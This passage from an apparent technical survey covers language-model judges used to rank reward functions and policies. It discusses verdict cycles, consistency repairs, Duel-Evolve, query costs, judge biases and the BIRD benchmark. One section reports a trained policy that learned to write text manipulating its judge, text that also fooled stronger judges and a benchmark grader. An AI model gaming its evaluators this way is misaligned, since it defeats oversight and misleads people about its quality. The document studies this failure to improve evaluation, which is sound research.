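Most of the remaining inconsistencies had the form "A ties with B, B ties with C, but A beats C", which made up 3.6% to 29.3% of triples. This pattern can be reasonable if A is slightly better than B and B slightly better than C, because the judge may detect only the larger difference between A and C. Counting such triples as failures penalises a judge for reporting ties between close options.

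### Four reward functions by hand

Suppose a judge compares four reward functions, A, B, C and D, through the policies trained on them. A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. A, B and C have two wins each and D has none, so the formula gives $4 - (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) = 1$ cycle. The maximum for four candidates is two, so the coefficient of consistency is 0.5.

Counting wins and fitting a regularised Bradley–Terry model both rule out D but leave the other three tied. Turning verdicts into scores always produces a consistent ranking, but this one doesn't identify a winner.

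Another approach is to look for the order that contradicts the fewest verdicts. Any such order puts D last, which leaves six ways to arrange the other three. Three of these arrangements contradict one verdict each and three contradict two, so there is still no unique answer.

The judge's confidence in each verdict can resolve the contradiction. Suppose the judge is 90% confident that A beats B, 80% that B beats C, and only 55% that C beats A, perhaps because it preferred C in 11 of 20 queries. If each confidence is the probability that the verdict is right, independently of the others, then the probability of each order is proportional to the product of three numbers, one for each verdict. The number is the confidence if the order agrees with the verdict, and 1 minus the confidence if it doesn't.

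| Order | Verdicts broken | Product |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | C over A | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.45 = **0.324** |
| C, A, B, D | B over C | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.099 |
| B, C, A, D | A over B | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.044 |
| A, C, B, D | B over C, C over A | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.081 |
| B, A, C, D | A over B, C over A | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.036 |
| C, B, A, D | A over B, B over C | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.011 |

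The best order contradicts only the weakest verdict, C over A. Dividing its product by the sum of all six products, 0.595, gives this order a probability of 54%, assuming that all six orders were equally likely beforehand. A comes first in two of the six orders, and their combined probability is 68%. A is therefore a reasonable choice but far from certain to be the right one, and the obvious next step would be to compare A with C more times.

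Counting fractional wins gives the same order. If a confidence of 0.9 counts as 0.9 wins for A and 0.1 for B, then A has 1.35 wins within the cycle, B has 0.90 and C has 0.75. Xu and colleagues fitted their Bradley–Terry model to fractional wins like these and found that they gave more accurate estimates than whole wins.

Finding the order that contradicts the fewest verdicts is called the minimum feedback arc set problem. A computer can check all 120 orders of five candidates instantly, but 16 candidates have about 21 trillion orders, so the search needs a more efficient method. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, repairing the verdicts by finding such an order helped little, because most documents had few or no cycles.

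Removing the weakest verdict can remove a correct one. Suppose the true order, from best to worst, is B, C, A, but the judge overlooks A's collisions whenever it watches A and B together. It then prefers A to B with 90% confidence. The repair keeps that false verdict and discards the weaker but correct verdict that C is better than A.

### Removing contradictions from training data

The methods so far repair a set of verdicts after the judge has given them. Other researchers have tried to train a judge that contradicts itself less. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this by filtering the verdicts a small judge learns from.

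A large model, Qwen2.5-Max, first compares every pair of answers to a question in both orders. ELSPR represents the results as a graph, with a one-way arrow for each preference that holds in both orders and a two-way arrow for each verdict that changes with the order. It then works in four steps.

1. It finds groups of answers in which a chain of arrows leads from every answer to every other. All cycles lie inside such groups, and preferences between groups are consistent.
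2. Within each group, it replaces the original verdicts. An answer with more wins now beats one with fewer, and answers with equal wins tie.
3. It compares the original verdicts with the rebuilt graph and discards those that disagree.
4. It trains the small judge on the rest.

In the four-candidate example, A, B and C form a group and D stands alone. Each member of the group has two wins, so the rebuilt graph contains only ties between them. ELSPR would discard the three verdicts in the cycle and keep the three wins over D.

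On the real data, the filter removed about 20% of verdicts. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B once on the full data and once on the filtered data, then tested both versions on answers from models that had supplied no training answers. With the filtered data, the share of answers in an inconsistent group fell from 64.3% to 50.5%. Removing a random 20% made little difference, so the gain came from the specific verdicts the filter removed rather than from the smaller dataset.

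These percentages look much worse than the cycle rates above because they count every answer marked as inconsistent. A single cycle marks at least three answers, and answers in groups linked by ties count too.

The judge became noticeably more consistent, but its agreement with people rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. The test had about 650 questions, so a difference this small could easily be chance.

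Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, found the same pattern with a method called REPAIR. It scores each option by subtracting its losses from its wins and dividing the result by its number of comparisons, then ranks the options by score. It then replaces the original verdicts with new ones that follow the ranking. This can add comparisons that nobody made, while ELSPR only removes some.

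Liu, Guo and colleagues took 14,800 human comparisons of text summaries and reversed 10% at random to simulate noise. They then used REPAIR to turn these into 30,900 consistent comparisons. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the noisy data and another on the repaired data, and tested both on 200 examples.

| Training data | Groups of five without a cycle | Verdict unchanged when order is swapped | Agreement with people |
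|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 81.1% | 70.2% | 64.3% |
| Noisy comparisons | 91.9% | 88.4% | 70.3% |
| Repaired comparisons | 95.4% | 91.2% | 70.1% |

Training on human comparisons helped on all three measures, even with the added noise. Repairing the comparisons improved consistency further but barely changed agreement with people.

In a third test, the prompt asked which summary was worse, and the judge reversed its answer about 61% of the time after training on either dataset. Adding comparisons with the reversed question raised this to 87.9%. Training for one kind of consistency therefore doesn't necessarily produce another.

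*Who can we trust?* (2026) describes two other methods. LLM-RankFusion merges rankings from several models, and TrustJudge combines the probabilities behind verdicts. The paper's own method estimates how reliable each judge is on each comparison.

### Making scores and comparisons agree

A judge can also contradict itself by scoring A higher than B and then choosing B in a direct comparison. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained models in three stages to avoid this.

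- The model learns from example judgements that include an explicit list of criteria.
- It sees pairs of judgements of the same case, one of which is swayed by the order, length or format of the answers, and learns to prefer the other.
- It judges the same answers several times, sometimes by scoring and sometimes by comparing, and receives a reward when the results agree.

FairJudge doesn't target cycles directly, but perfect agreement between a judge's separate scores and its comparisons would eliminate them, because separate scores can't form a cycle. The trained model's scores and comparisons agreed only 65.5% of the time, up from 60.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B, the model it started from.

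Here the judge did become more accurate, and its agreement with human labels on a test set rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. Without the third stage, which rewarded consistency, agreement was 74.5%, so that stage may have contributed about two percentage points. The rest of the gain came with new training examples, which also contained information about the right answers.

Making a judge's comparisons agree with its scores could reduce accuracy if the judge changed the more accurate of the two. On Lunar Lander, comparisons were more accurate than scores, so a judge that adjusted its comparisons to fit its scores would have become less accurate.

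### Consistent and wrong

Suppose a judge always prefers the longer of two reward programs, and no two programs have the same length. Its verdicts never form a cycle, so its coefficient of consistency is 1. It also gives the same verdicts when the programs are shown in the opposite order or the comparisons are repeated. But the judge hasn't evaluated what the programs reward, and if the longer program is better in half of all pairs, it is right only half the time.

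The formula $p(1-p)$ also doesn't distinguish a judge that is usually right from one that is usually wrong. It gives 19% both for a judge that is right 74% of the time and for one that is wrong 74% of the time. It gives 0% for a judge that is always wrong, because such a judge never contradicts itself.

The formula also can't be used to estimate a judge's accuracy from its measured cycle rate. GPT-4o's rate of 4.7% would correspond to an accuracy of 95% if its errors were independent, but language models rarely agree with people that often. Yu and colleagues chose Qwen2.5-Max as their teacher partly because it agreed with people 68.9% of the time, which they considered exceptional. A judge that produces few cycles but often disagrees with people probably makes systematic errors or consistently applies different criteria.

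Liu, Guo and colleagues' measurements on summaries show that consistency can be a poor guide to accuracy. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B were about equally consistent, with no cycle in 95.1% and 94.8% of groups of five, but Mistral-7B agreed with people on 63.6% of pairs and Gemma-2-9B on 73.8%. Reasoning step by step made DeepSeek-V2 less consistent, from 93.1% to 79.4%, but slightly raised its agreement with people, from 72.7% to 74.9%. Choosing the DeepSeek-V2 prompt with fewer cycles would therefore have meant choosing the less accurate one.

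Consistency still matters in practice because some ranking methods save comparisons by assuming that if A beats B and B beats C, A would beat C. Liu, Guo and colleagues tested one such method, based on merge sort. Phi-3-mini was slightly less accurate than GPT-3.5 but had fewer cycles, and its rankings matched people's about as well, with a correlation of 0.339 against 0.335 for GPT-3.5. Mistral-7B had the fewest cycles of the three but also the lowest accuracy, and its correlation was only 0.277.

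If errors are independent, the absence of cycles is also some evidence that the winner is right. If each verdict on the five racing agents has a 74% chance of being right, adding up the probabilities of all consistent outcomes shows that 23% of rounds would have no cycle. In those rounds, the best agent would come first 65% of the time, compared with 46% in rounds with a cycle. But even without cycles, the whole order would be right only 22% of the time.

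A judge can also be consistent within one run but rank the candidates differently in the next. Pokharel and colleagues describe an extreme case, a judge that shuffles the candidates and then answers every comparison by that order. Each run is free of cycles, but rankings from different runs are unrelated. They tested three language models on deciding who should get housing help or emergency treatment first. Llama's verdicts had the fewest cycles within a run, while Qwen's rankings changed least between runs. Pokharel and colleagues recommend measuring both, and note that neither measure can detect a perfectly consistent bias.

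Brocai and Becker asked which kinds of consistency predict accurate rankings. They compared each judge's consistency with how well its ranking matched human rankings, using 12 results from six judges on two datasets.

| Measure of the judge | Rank correlation with ranking accuracy |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent triples | −0.61 |
| Same verdict in both orders, all pairs | 0.56 |
| Same verdict in both orders, closest quarter of pairs | 0.25 |
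| Same verdict in both orders, furthest quarter of pairs | 0.90 |

Only the last correlation was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. With 12 results, the test could have missed a moderate relationship, so the first two rows don't show that overall consistency is useless.

The difference arises because a mistake between two similar options barely changes the ranking, while a mistake between very different ones can move an option a long way. Brocai and Becker also simulated judges that each agreed with people on exactly 60% of pairs but made their mistakes on different pairs. The final ranking became less accurate as more of the mistakes fell on pairs of very different options.

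Tests of a reward-function judge should therefore include pairs whose policies differ greatly in quality. A verdict that changes with the order of presentation is a warning sign for these pairs, but not for pairs of nearly equal policies. The judge's own verdicts can't establish which policies differ greatly. Brocai and Becker used human ratings for this. For reward functions, it requires a fitness measure or people who watch the policies.

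## Duel-Evolve: the same model writes and compares the candidates

A judge that sometimes contradicts itself can still guide a search, as long as the search tracks how uncertain its ranking is and asks for more comparisons where the uncertainty matters. *DUEL-EVOLVE* (Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes such a search, in which one language model both writes and compares the candidates. The candidates are answers to maths questions and short programs, not reward functions, but the setting resembles reward design without a fitness measure because each candidate has a true quality that the search can't observe.

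### How the search works

The model first writes a batch of candidates from the problem statement alone. The system then repeats three steps.

1. It fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the verdicts so far, which gives each candidate a score and a standard deviation.
2. It picks a batch of pairs, and the model judges each pair in both orders.
3. It picks several strong candidates as parents and shows them to the model with their scores. The model writes improved versions, which join the pool.

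When the budget runs out, the candidate with the highest score is the final answer.

The fit penalises large scores, like the regularised fit described earlier. In the Bayesian reading, the penalty expresses a prior belief that scores follow a normal distribution around 0 with standard deviation $\sigma_0$. The uncertainty of candidate $i$'s score then follows from

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_0^2} + \sum_j p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$$

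where the sum runs over $i$'s comparisons so far and $p_{ij}$ is the fitted probability that $i$ beats that opponent. A comparison with an equal opponent adds 0.25 to the sum, while one that $i$ had a 95% chance of winning adds only 0.05. With $\sigma_0 = 1$, twelve comparisons with equal opponents reduce the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5. Twelve comparisons with much weaker opponents reduce it only to 0.8. The formula treats the opponents' scores as known, so it somewhat understates the uncertainty.

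Step 2 is based on Double Thompson Sampling, a method for finding the best of several options from noisy comparisons. The method draws a random score for each candidate from that candidate's distribution and picks the candidate with the highest score, then draws again to find an opponent. Candidates more likely to be the best therefore get more comparisons. Duel-Evolve approximates this method by drawing scores and pairing the candidates with the highest ones.

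Suppose candidate A has a score of 1.0 and B has a score of 0.6, both with a standard deviation of 0.3. C is new and has a score of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.9. D has a score of −1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.4. C's draw exceeds A's 26% of the time, compared with 17% for B's. C gets more chances than B, despite its lower score, because less is known about it. D's draw almost never exceeds A's.

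The system also stops comparing candidates that are almost certainly not the best. With margins of two standard deviations, A's score is at least 0.4 and D's is at most −0.2, so D drops out. Verdicts from D's past comparisons stay in the fit because they still provide information about its opponents.

Duel-Evolve keeps a verdict only if it is the same in both orders, and discards the rest instead of counting them as ties. This can exaggerate a difference. If A wins two comparisons against B and the verdict changes with the order in eight others, the fit uses a record of 2–0, while counting the eight as ties would give 6–4. Discarded verdicts also leave the uncertainty unchanged, so the system may keep choosing a pair that the judge can't tell apart.

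### Results on maths and code

The maths test used 150 multiple-choice word problems from MathBench. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, both wrote and compared the candidates, writing 12 per generation for 150 generations. Duel-Evolve reached 94% accuracy, 22 percentage points above the strongest baseline (the paper's abstract gives 20). That baseline, Feedback Descent, revises a single answer and keeps a new version only if it beats the old one.

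Accuracy rose from 57% to 90% in the first ten generations and reached 94% by generation 64. Each question had only four possible answers, so a large pool probably contained the right one early on, and the search had to select it. But selection alone doesn't explain the result, because another baseline, best-of-N, used the same pairwise judging on independently written answers and did about as well as a simple majority vote. The revisions, the larger number of comparisons or both must have helped.

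The programming test ran the larger Gemma 3 27B on 99 LiveCodeBench problems. Duel-Evolve solved 37.4% of them, over 12 percentage points more than Feedback Descent and GEPA, which improves the prompt. Best-of-N was more competitive here than on the maths problems. The judge saw each program's results on one to four public tests as well as its code. The published baselines don't include a version that chose parents at random, which would show how much the judge's verdicts contributed.

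### What would carry over to reward functions

Duel-Evolve's uncertainty estimates would be the easiest part to add to the Gran Turismo system, which takes the highest-scoring of five agents as the winner, however small its lead. With a standard deviation for each score, the system could detect when two agents were too close to separate, and then compare them again or pass both reward functions to the next round. It could also keep earlier winners in the pool, which would show whether a new winner is worse than the last one.

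Duel-Evolve writes about 1,800 answers per maths question, and each takes one model call. A search for reward functions that trains a policy on each candidate would need too much compute to try that many.

The judge would also have a harder task if it read the reward code, because it would have to predict how training would go. If it compares trained policies instead, more comparisons make the ranking of those policies more certain, but they don't show whether another training run on the same rewards would give the same ranking.

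### The cost of comparing

With $n$ candidates there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and judging each in both orders takes $n(n-1)$ queries. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme for training language models that needs fewer queries. It picks one answer at random as a "pivot" and compares every other answer with it in both orders, which takes $2(n-1)$ queries.

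| Candidates | Pairs | Queries, all pairs in both orders | Queries, one fixed opponent in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 8 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 2,450 | 98 |

Using a fixed opponent, or pivot, cuts the number of queries by a factor of $n/2$, which is 2.5 for five candidates and 25 for fifty, but it also provides less information. If the judge only names a winner, the other 49 of fifty candidates fall into at most three groups: those that beat the pivot in both orders, those that lose in both, and those that win in one order and lose in the other. Candidates in the top group tie for first place. A judge that also gives scores, as Aggarwal and colleagues' does, loses less information. Still, *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), which tested pivots for judging the quality of text, found that they made the trained models worse overall.

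Sorting needs fewer comparisons than judging every pair, but cycles in the verdicts make the result less reliable. *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025) describes a method based on heapsort, which takes on the order of $n \log n$ comparisons. Sorting 50 candidates takes at least 215 comparisons in the worst case, while judging every pair takes 1,225.

Judging each pair in only one order would halve the number of judge calls in any of these schemes, but this is risky when the judge reads code. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found accuracy gaps of 8% to 24% for general-purpose models and 10% to 45% for models fine-tuned as judges, and attributes them largely to the order of the options.

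When each candidate needs a trained policy, training usually takes far longer than judging. If training takes an hour per policy and a query takes ten seconds, fifty policies take 50 hours to train, and judging all pairs in both orders takes 6.8 hours. Comparing each candidate only with one fixed opponent would cut the judging to 16 minutes but shorten the whole search by only about 11%. With five candidates, training takes five hours and all 20 queries take just over three minutes. Training took much longer in the racing experiments, so making fewer comparisons would have made even less difference there.

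Using fewer comparisons matters mainly when the comparisons require no training, as when the judge reads reward code. It also matters when people or a model label pairs of stored trajectories to test candidates before training.

### Which pairs are most informative

The best choice of pairs depends on the goal of the search. To find the best $k$ answers in a set, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, chose the comparisons expected to do most to settle which answers belonged in the top $k$. This worked better than methods that ignored the boundary between the top $k$ and the rest. It beat Thompson sampling when the judge's verdict on a given pair was fixed in advance, but had no clear advantage over it when repeated queries could give different verdicts.

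Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, instead chose pairs of answers for people to label so that a language model could learn from the labels. They proved that, with $n$ labels, the trained model's shortfall from the best achievable policy is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big)$$

Here $\Sigma_D$ describes how much information the chosen mix of pairs gives about each possible change to the model, and $\Sigma_D^{\dagger}$ is its (generalised) inverse. The matrix $I$ describes how much an error in each of those directions would matter. A good choice of pairs therefore concentrates on the uncertainty that affects the final policy.

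In simulations, choosing pairs by this formula gave much better policies than choosing them uniformly. Favouring the answers the model was most likely to write did worst and hardly improved with more labels. In a test with film reviews, the model wrote eight continuations for each of 175 prompts, and the researchers labelled one pair per prompt. Choosing that pair by the formula gave better results than choosing it arbitrarily. The formula also did better in a test on chatbot answers, where GPT-4.1 judged the trained models' output.

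These experiments aimed to train a model on many labels, not to find one winner. For choosing among reward functions with stored trajectories, a simpler rule follows from the trajectory alignment coefficient. If every candidate orders a pair of trajectories the same way, the judge's preference on that pair can't help to choose among the candidates. Suppose two reward functions agree on 60 of the 66 possible pairs of 12 trajectories. A system could run both functions on the trajectories first, then ask the judge only about the six pairs they order differently.

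If a pair is uncertain because the judge can't tell the options apart, another query is wasted. *LLM-Assisted Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026) tested selection rules on a battery-design problem, with GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge and a limit of 24 queries. With two rules that picked the most uncertain pairs, the judge abstained 15 or 16 times. With a rule that picked pairs to reduce the model's overall uncertainty the most, it abstained 12 times.

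Merging equivalent candidates also saves queries. *BOSS* (2026), a method for choosing among answers to reasoning problems, groups samples that give the same answer and compares only one representative of each group. It then uses its remaining queries on the groups that could still win. Duel-Evolve removes programs whose syntax tree duplicates another's. If only alignment matters, and not learning speed, a search for reward functions could also merge rewards that differ only by a positive factor or a potential-based bonus.

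A Bradley–Terry fit has an advantage over counting wins when a search compares only some of the pairs. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) reports that this advantage is small but consistent.

### One model in both roles

Using one model to write and judge candidates is convenient, but it removes a possible check. If the model misreads the task, it may write a reward function for the wrong goal and then prefer the policy that pursues that goal best. GPT-4 misread "open the cabinet drawer" in the self-alignment experiments, and a mistake like that could affect both writing and judging. CoRe reduced this risk by using an OpenAI model to write the code and a Google model to judge the clips. Different models can still make the same mistake, particularly if they receive the same ambiguous description.

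Aggarwal and colleagues found that training a language model on another model's judgements worked well only if the judge was clearly more capable. Their main experiments paired a 32-billion-parameter judge with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Duel-Evolve improved its answers even though the same model wrote and judged them. This may be because it uses verdicts only to choose among candidates, not to train the model. Choosing between two worked answers may also be easier than writing a correct one, as Karlekar and colleagues argue.

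A model may also prefer its own work. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tests for this by comparing the scores a judge gives its own answers with trusted scores for the same answers. The paper points out that a judge may score its own answers higher than other models' answers because they really are better. If a judge gives its own answers an average of 8 and the trusted average is also 8, there is no sign of bias, even if it gives other models' answers an average of 6.

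For code, tests can supply the trusted verdicts. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) measures a judge's bias as the share of programs it accepts minus the share that pass the tests, calculated separately for each model that wrote the code. If a judge accepts eight of ten programs and six pass, the bias is +0.2. A higher bias for the judge's own programs than for other models' would indicate self-preference. Opposite errors can cancel out, so a judge that accepts five bad programs and rejects five good ones has a bias of zero, although all ten verdicts are wrong. For reward functions, a fitness measure would have to replace the tests.

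In a search like Duel-Evolve, the same model writes and judges all the candidates, so a general preference for its own work favours them all equally. That preference matters more when the pool also contains rewards written by people or other models. Even when the judge wrote every candidate, it might favour those in its most typical style. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of code judges, gives stylistic similarity as a reason to expect favouritism between models of the same family. If the judge sees only videos of the trained policies, the style of the code can't influence it directly.

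*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) found that other surface features of code also affect judges. Of the features that made judges more lenient, a statement in the code claiming that it was correct had the largest effect. Renaming variables made judges more lenient in 80% of the cases tested and shifted the results by 4.3 percentage points on average. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. A system that has a model read reward code could first remove the comments and standardise the names, but this would also remove any useful explanation in them.

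### Selecting for what the judge likes

Each round of a search selects for quality and for features that the judge is biased towards. Suppose these two traits are independent, vary equally among the candidates, and count equally in the judge's verdicts. The top-ranked of five candidates is then on average 0.82 standard deviations above the mean on each trait. If the verdicts depended only on quality, the winner's quality would average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. With 50 candidates, the figures are 1.59 and 2.25. A larger pool therefore gives a winner that is better on average but also benefits more from the judge's biases.

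Karlekar and colleagues warn that Duel-Evolve will amplify a systematic bias of this kind, such as a preference for confidence over correctness. On programming problems, the prompt for new candidates also includes the judge's explanations of a parent's recent win and recent loss. These explanations can help the model fix a real fault, but they can also teach it what the judge prefers.

More comparisons can't remove such a bias. Xu, Zeng and colleagues prove this for a Bradley–Terry model in which the judge adds a bonus $c$ to options with some feature, such as elaborate wording. Let $x_i$ be 1 if option $i$ has the feature and 0 otherwise. Its apparent quality is

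$$\theta_i + c\,x_i = (\theta_i + \delta x_i) + (c - \delta)\,x_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is its true quality and $\delta$ can be any number. The two sides give the same probability for every verdict. A judge that overrates elaborate answers by one point therefore behaves exactly like an unbiased judge in a world where elaborate answers are one point better. Multiplying the number of comparisons by 26 added no information about which was the case.

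A correction can still work if it assumes that quality is unrelated to the feature. In a controlled test where that assumption was true, Llama 3.1 8B's uncorrected verdicts identified half of the five best answers on average, and the corrected ones identified 82%. The correction raised this share by 20 to 32 percentage points for five inexpensive judges but didn't help the strongest models, which showed no such bias. On datasets where better answers also tended to have the feature, the correction made the rankings worse.

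One solution is to show the judge the same content with and without the feature, so that any difference in the verdicts must come from the feature. For reward functions, a system could test the same code with and without comments, or have a different model rewrite the code in that model's style without changing what it computes. The second test would measure the judge's preference for its own style. A few trusted labels can also show whether a correction helps, and Xu, Zeng and colleagues found that ten or more labelled options were enough to avoid harmful corrections in their tests. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) takes known biases into account when choosing which comparisons to collect. Combining several judges, weighted by their estimated reliability as in *Who can we trust?*, may help if the judges have different biases.

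### Training directly against a judge

Training a policy on a judge's verdicts puts much more optimization pressure on the judge than picking the best of a few candidates does. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of training in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge and trained smaller judges to imitate it. They then trained other language models on the smaller judges' verdicts and had the reference judge evaluate the results.

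In the pairwise version, the small judge compared the answers in each group with one another, and an answer's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. A version of the judge that gave its verdict directly agreed with the reference judge on 90.0% of test pairs, and a version that reasoned first agreed on 94.8%. The policy trained with the direct judge came to do well with that judge while its results with the reference judge got worse, whereas the policy trained with the reasoning judge did well with both.

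In the second result, the policy appeared to succeed because it had learned to write text that manipulated the judge, not because its answers were better. The researchers discovered this when they read the answers. The same kind of text worked on the stronger reference judge and on GPT-4.1, which judges a widely used benchmark. A policy with only 8 billion parameters scored close to o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, on that benchmark. A second, stronger judge would therefore not have exposed the problem. The 94.8% agreement rate on ordinary pairs would not have exposed it either, because the exploitative answers appeared only during training.

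Training with the pairwise judge took about six times as long as with a judge that scored answers one at a time, so this part of the study covered only one base policy. Policies trained on scores from reasoning judges learned similar tricks, so the problem isn't specific to pairwise comparisons.

A robot policy in a system like Gran Turismo's trains on ordinary reward code and never receives the judge's verdicts, so it has no direct way to learn what behaviour the judge wrongly prefers. The search can still select such behaviour by chance, but a few rounds with five agents each give it far fewer opportunities than hundreds of training steps would. Systems like CoRe are closer to Liu, Yu and colleagues' setting, because they turn a judge's verdicts into a learned reward. The policy then trains on an imitation of the judge and can exploit its errors.

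## Checking model judges against measured behaviour: BIRD and ROOT

A stronger judge can miss the same problems as the judge it is checking, so the most reliable check is to measure the behaviour itself. Simulators allow this because they record forces, speeds and contacts that a video may not show. Two papers from October 2026 compare such measurements with the opinions of people and vision-language models. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares reward-design methods on the BIRD benchmark. In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) search for rewards that make robots move in a requested style. Most of the judges in both papers score one policy at a time instead of comparing two, which limits how far the findings apply to pairwise comparison.

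### RDA: scoring a policy subtask by subtask

BIRD's main model judge comes from the Reward Design Agent (RDA). *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) introduced RDA because Eureka uses only numerical feedback. For example, if a simulated humanoid is told to push a package to a target but throws it there instead, the success rate still looks perfect.

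RDA uses GPT-5 to split the instruction into about five to ten subtasks and to write candidate rewards based on them. After training, GPT-5 receives frames from a run, the reward code and the value of each reward component over time. It scores each subtask 1 for success, 0.5 for partial success or 0 for failure, and gives a reason for each score. The candidate with the highest average score wins, and GPT-5 uses the reasons to revise the reward and, if necessary, the wording of the subtasks.

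In one run, the humanoid leaned its torso against the package instead of pushing with both hands. GPT-5 scored the hand-contact subtask 0.5, citing the pictures and low contact values (0.14 and 0.25). It then changed the reward function so that moving the package forward earned reward only while both hands touched it. Over the search, the policy's alignment with the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

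These alignment scores come from another vision-language model, GPT-4.1, which might misjudge the same behaviour that GPT-5 does. The success rates are more reliable evidence because the simulator measures them. On two tasks, adding the analysis of runs to a version of Eureka raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. On four humanoid tasks, RDA had higher alignment than Eureka (0.70 against 0.47) but a slightly lower success rate.

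Lee and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate each policy separately because it could take in only a limited amount of video at once. Scores may also not be comparable within the search, because the subtask list can change between rounds. A 0.8 in round two and a 0.8 in round four may refer to different requirements. RDA returns the best-scoring reward from the whole search, which could favour a policy judged against an easier list. Comparing the two policies directly would avoid this.

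### Six methods with matched training budgets

The BIRD researchers expressed 14 published methods as settings of a single program, so methods that share a step also share its code. They compared six of them, Eureka, REvolve, R*, RF-Agent, CARD and RDA, on 21 simulated tasks from four suites:

- Meta-World, with ten table-top tasks for a robot arm;
- MuJoCo, with five standard control tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop;
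- Assistax, with four tasks in which a robot helps a person, for instance by scratching an itch;
- HumanoidBench, from which they took walking and crawling.

Each search trained 40 policies, eight in each of five rounds, except CARD, which trained only four. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards and was also RDA's judge.

REvolve was the strongest existing method overall and fell behind only RDA on HumanoidBench. No other method consistently beat the rest. Hazra and colleagues designed REvolve around human preferences, but the version in this comparison used none. It ranked candidates by the reference reward or, on Meta-World, by the built-in success signal. It also had three groups of candidates instead of 13, because eight new candidates per round would have left most groups with one member. REvolve's lead is therefore evidence about its search procedure and doesn't show how well people's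 comparisons select rewards.

BIRD also includes the Gran Turismo method, with a language model in place of the person who comments on the winner. It leaves this method out of the six-way comparison and uses it only to study how far each round's best reward was from the reference reward. On Meta-World, the distance was about 0.3 for Gran Turismo, 0.2 for Eureka, RDA and CARD, and 0.65 for random rewards. Gran Turismo's larger distance than Eureka, RDA and CARD isn't evidence against pairwise selection, because distance hardly predicted how well policies performed.

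### Thirty design choices, but no test of pairwise selection

To find out which parts of these methods matter, the researchers switched on 30 design choices in Eureka, RDA and CARD wherever they applied. They used nine tasks, with five searches for each combination, and measured the change in benchmark score. Only four choices clearly helped:

- evaluating the policy from the point in training where it earned the most under its own reward, instead of the final policy;
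- summarising the feedback for the model that writes the rewards;
- showing that model a history of four turns;
- ranking candidates by measured task success.

If none of the 30 choices had an effect, we would still expect one or two to have a 95% interval that excludes zero. Four choices showed clear gains, which is more than that, but one of the four could still be luck.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* doesn't estimate the difference between scoring and pairwise comparison, because none of the 30 choices replaces one with the other. Ma and colleagues chose pairwise comparison for Gran Turismo for its robustness, citing earlier work. The closest test in BIRD is asking the vision-language judge repeatedly. This brought no clear benefit, but it is weak evidence about comparing two policies directly.

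The missing experiment would add little computation to a search. Comparing every pair of candidates in all five rounds would take 140 comparisons, or 280 with both presentation orders. RDA's judge already rates 120 runs in each search, three for every policy. Policy training, which takes the most computation, would stay the same.

### ERA-U and ERA-S: a model's rating against a measurement

BIRD does contain a direct test of what a search loses when a model's rating replaces a measurement. The researchers started from RDA and tried 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks. They stopped at one whose success rate was 0.21 higher than RDA's and named it ERA-U. It makes five additions:

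- The model describes the idea behind a reward before writing the code.
- Each candidate is represented by the policy from its best point in training, as judged by its own reward.
- The judge gives a score on a continuous scale, and does so twice.
- The judge sees data on the simulator's state as well as frames.
- The previous winner stays in place unless a new candidate beats it.

ERA-S differs from ERA-U in a single setting, which ranks candidates by the reference reward instead of the judge's completion rating.

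To compare all the methods, the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the benchmark scores, counting a win whenever a run of one method scored higher than a run of another on the same task. ERA-S came first and ERA-U second. However, the paper also says that ERA-U ranks above every supervised method (one whose search uses a measured score) except REvolve. Both statements can be true if ERA-U's lead over REvolve was too small to count as a clear difference. On that reading, ERA-U beat Eureka, R*, RF-Agent and CARD, and was about level with REvolve.

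This is a good result for a search that relies on a model's opinion, but it doesn't mean that the opinion was more useful than the measurements available to Eureka, because ERA-U had other advantages, such as starting each new policy from the best one so far. The comparison with ERA-S isolates the ranking signal, and the measurement did better in that comparison. Excluding one task that every method solved, ERA-S had the highest average score on nine of the other 20 tasks and ERA-U on three, and they tied for first on one.

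ERA-U also benefited indirectly from measurements. None of its searches used the benchmark score, but the researchers used measured success to choose among the 24 configurations. The two methods still ranked first and second when the researchers excluded every task they had used during development.

### What people could judge from video

Two of the researchers rated 257 clips of trained policies for completion without knowing which method produced each clip. The simulator supplied a benchmark score for the episode in each clip. Both measures run from 0 to 1 in this table.

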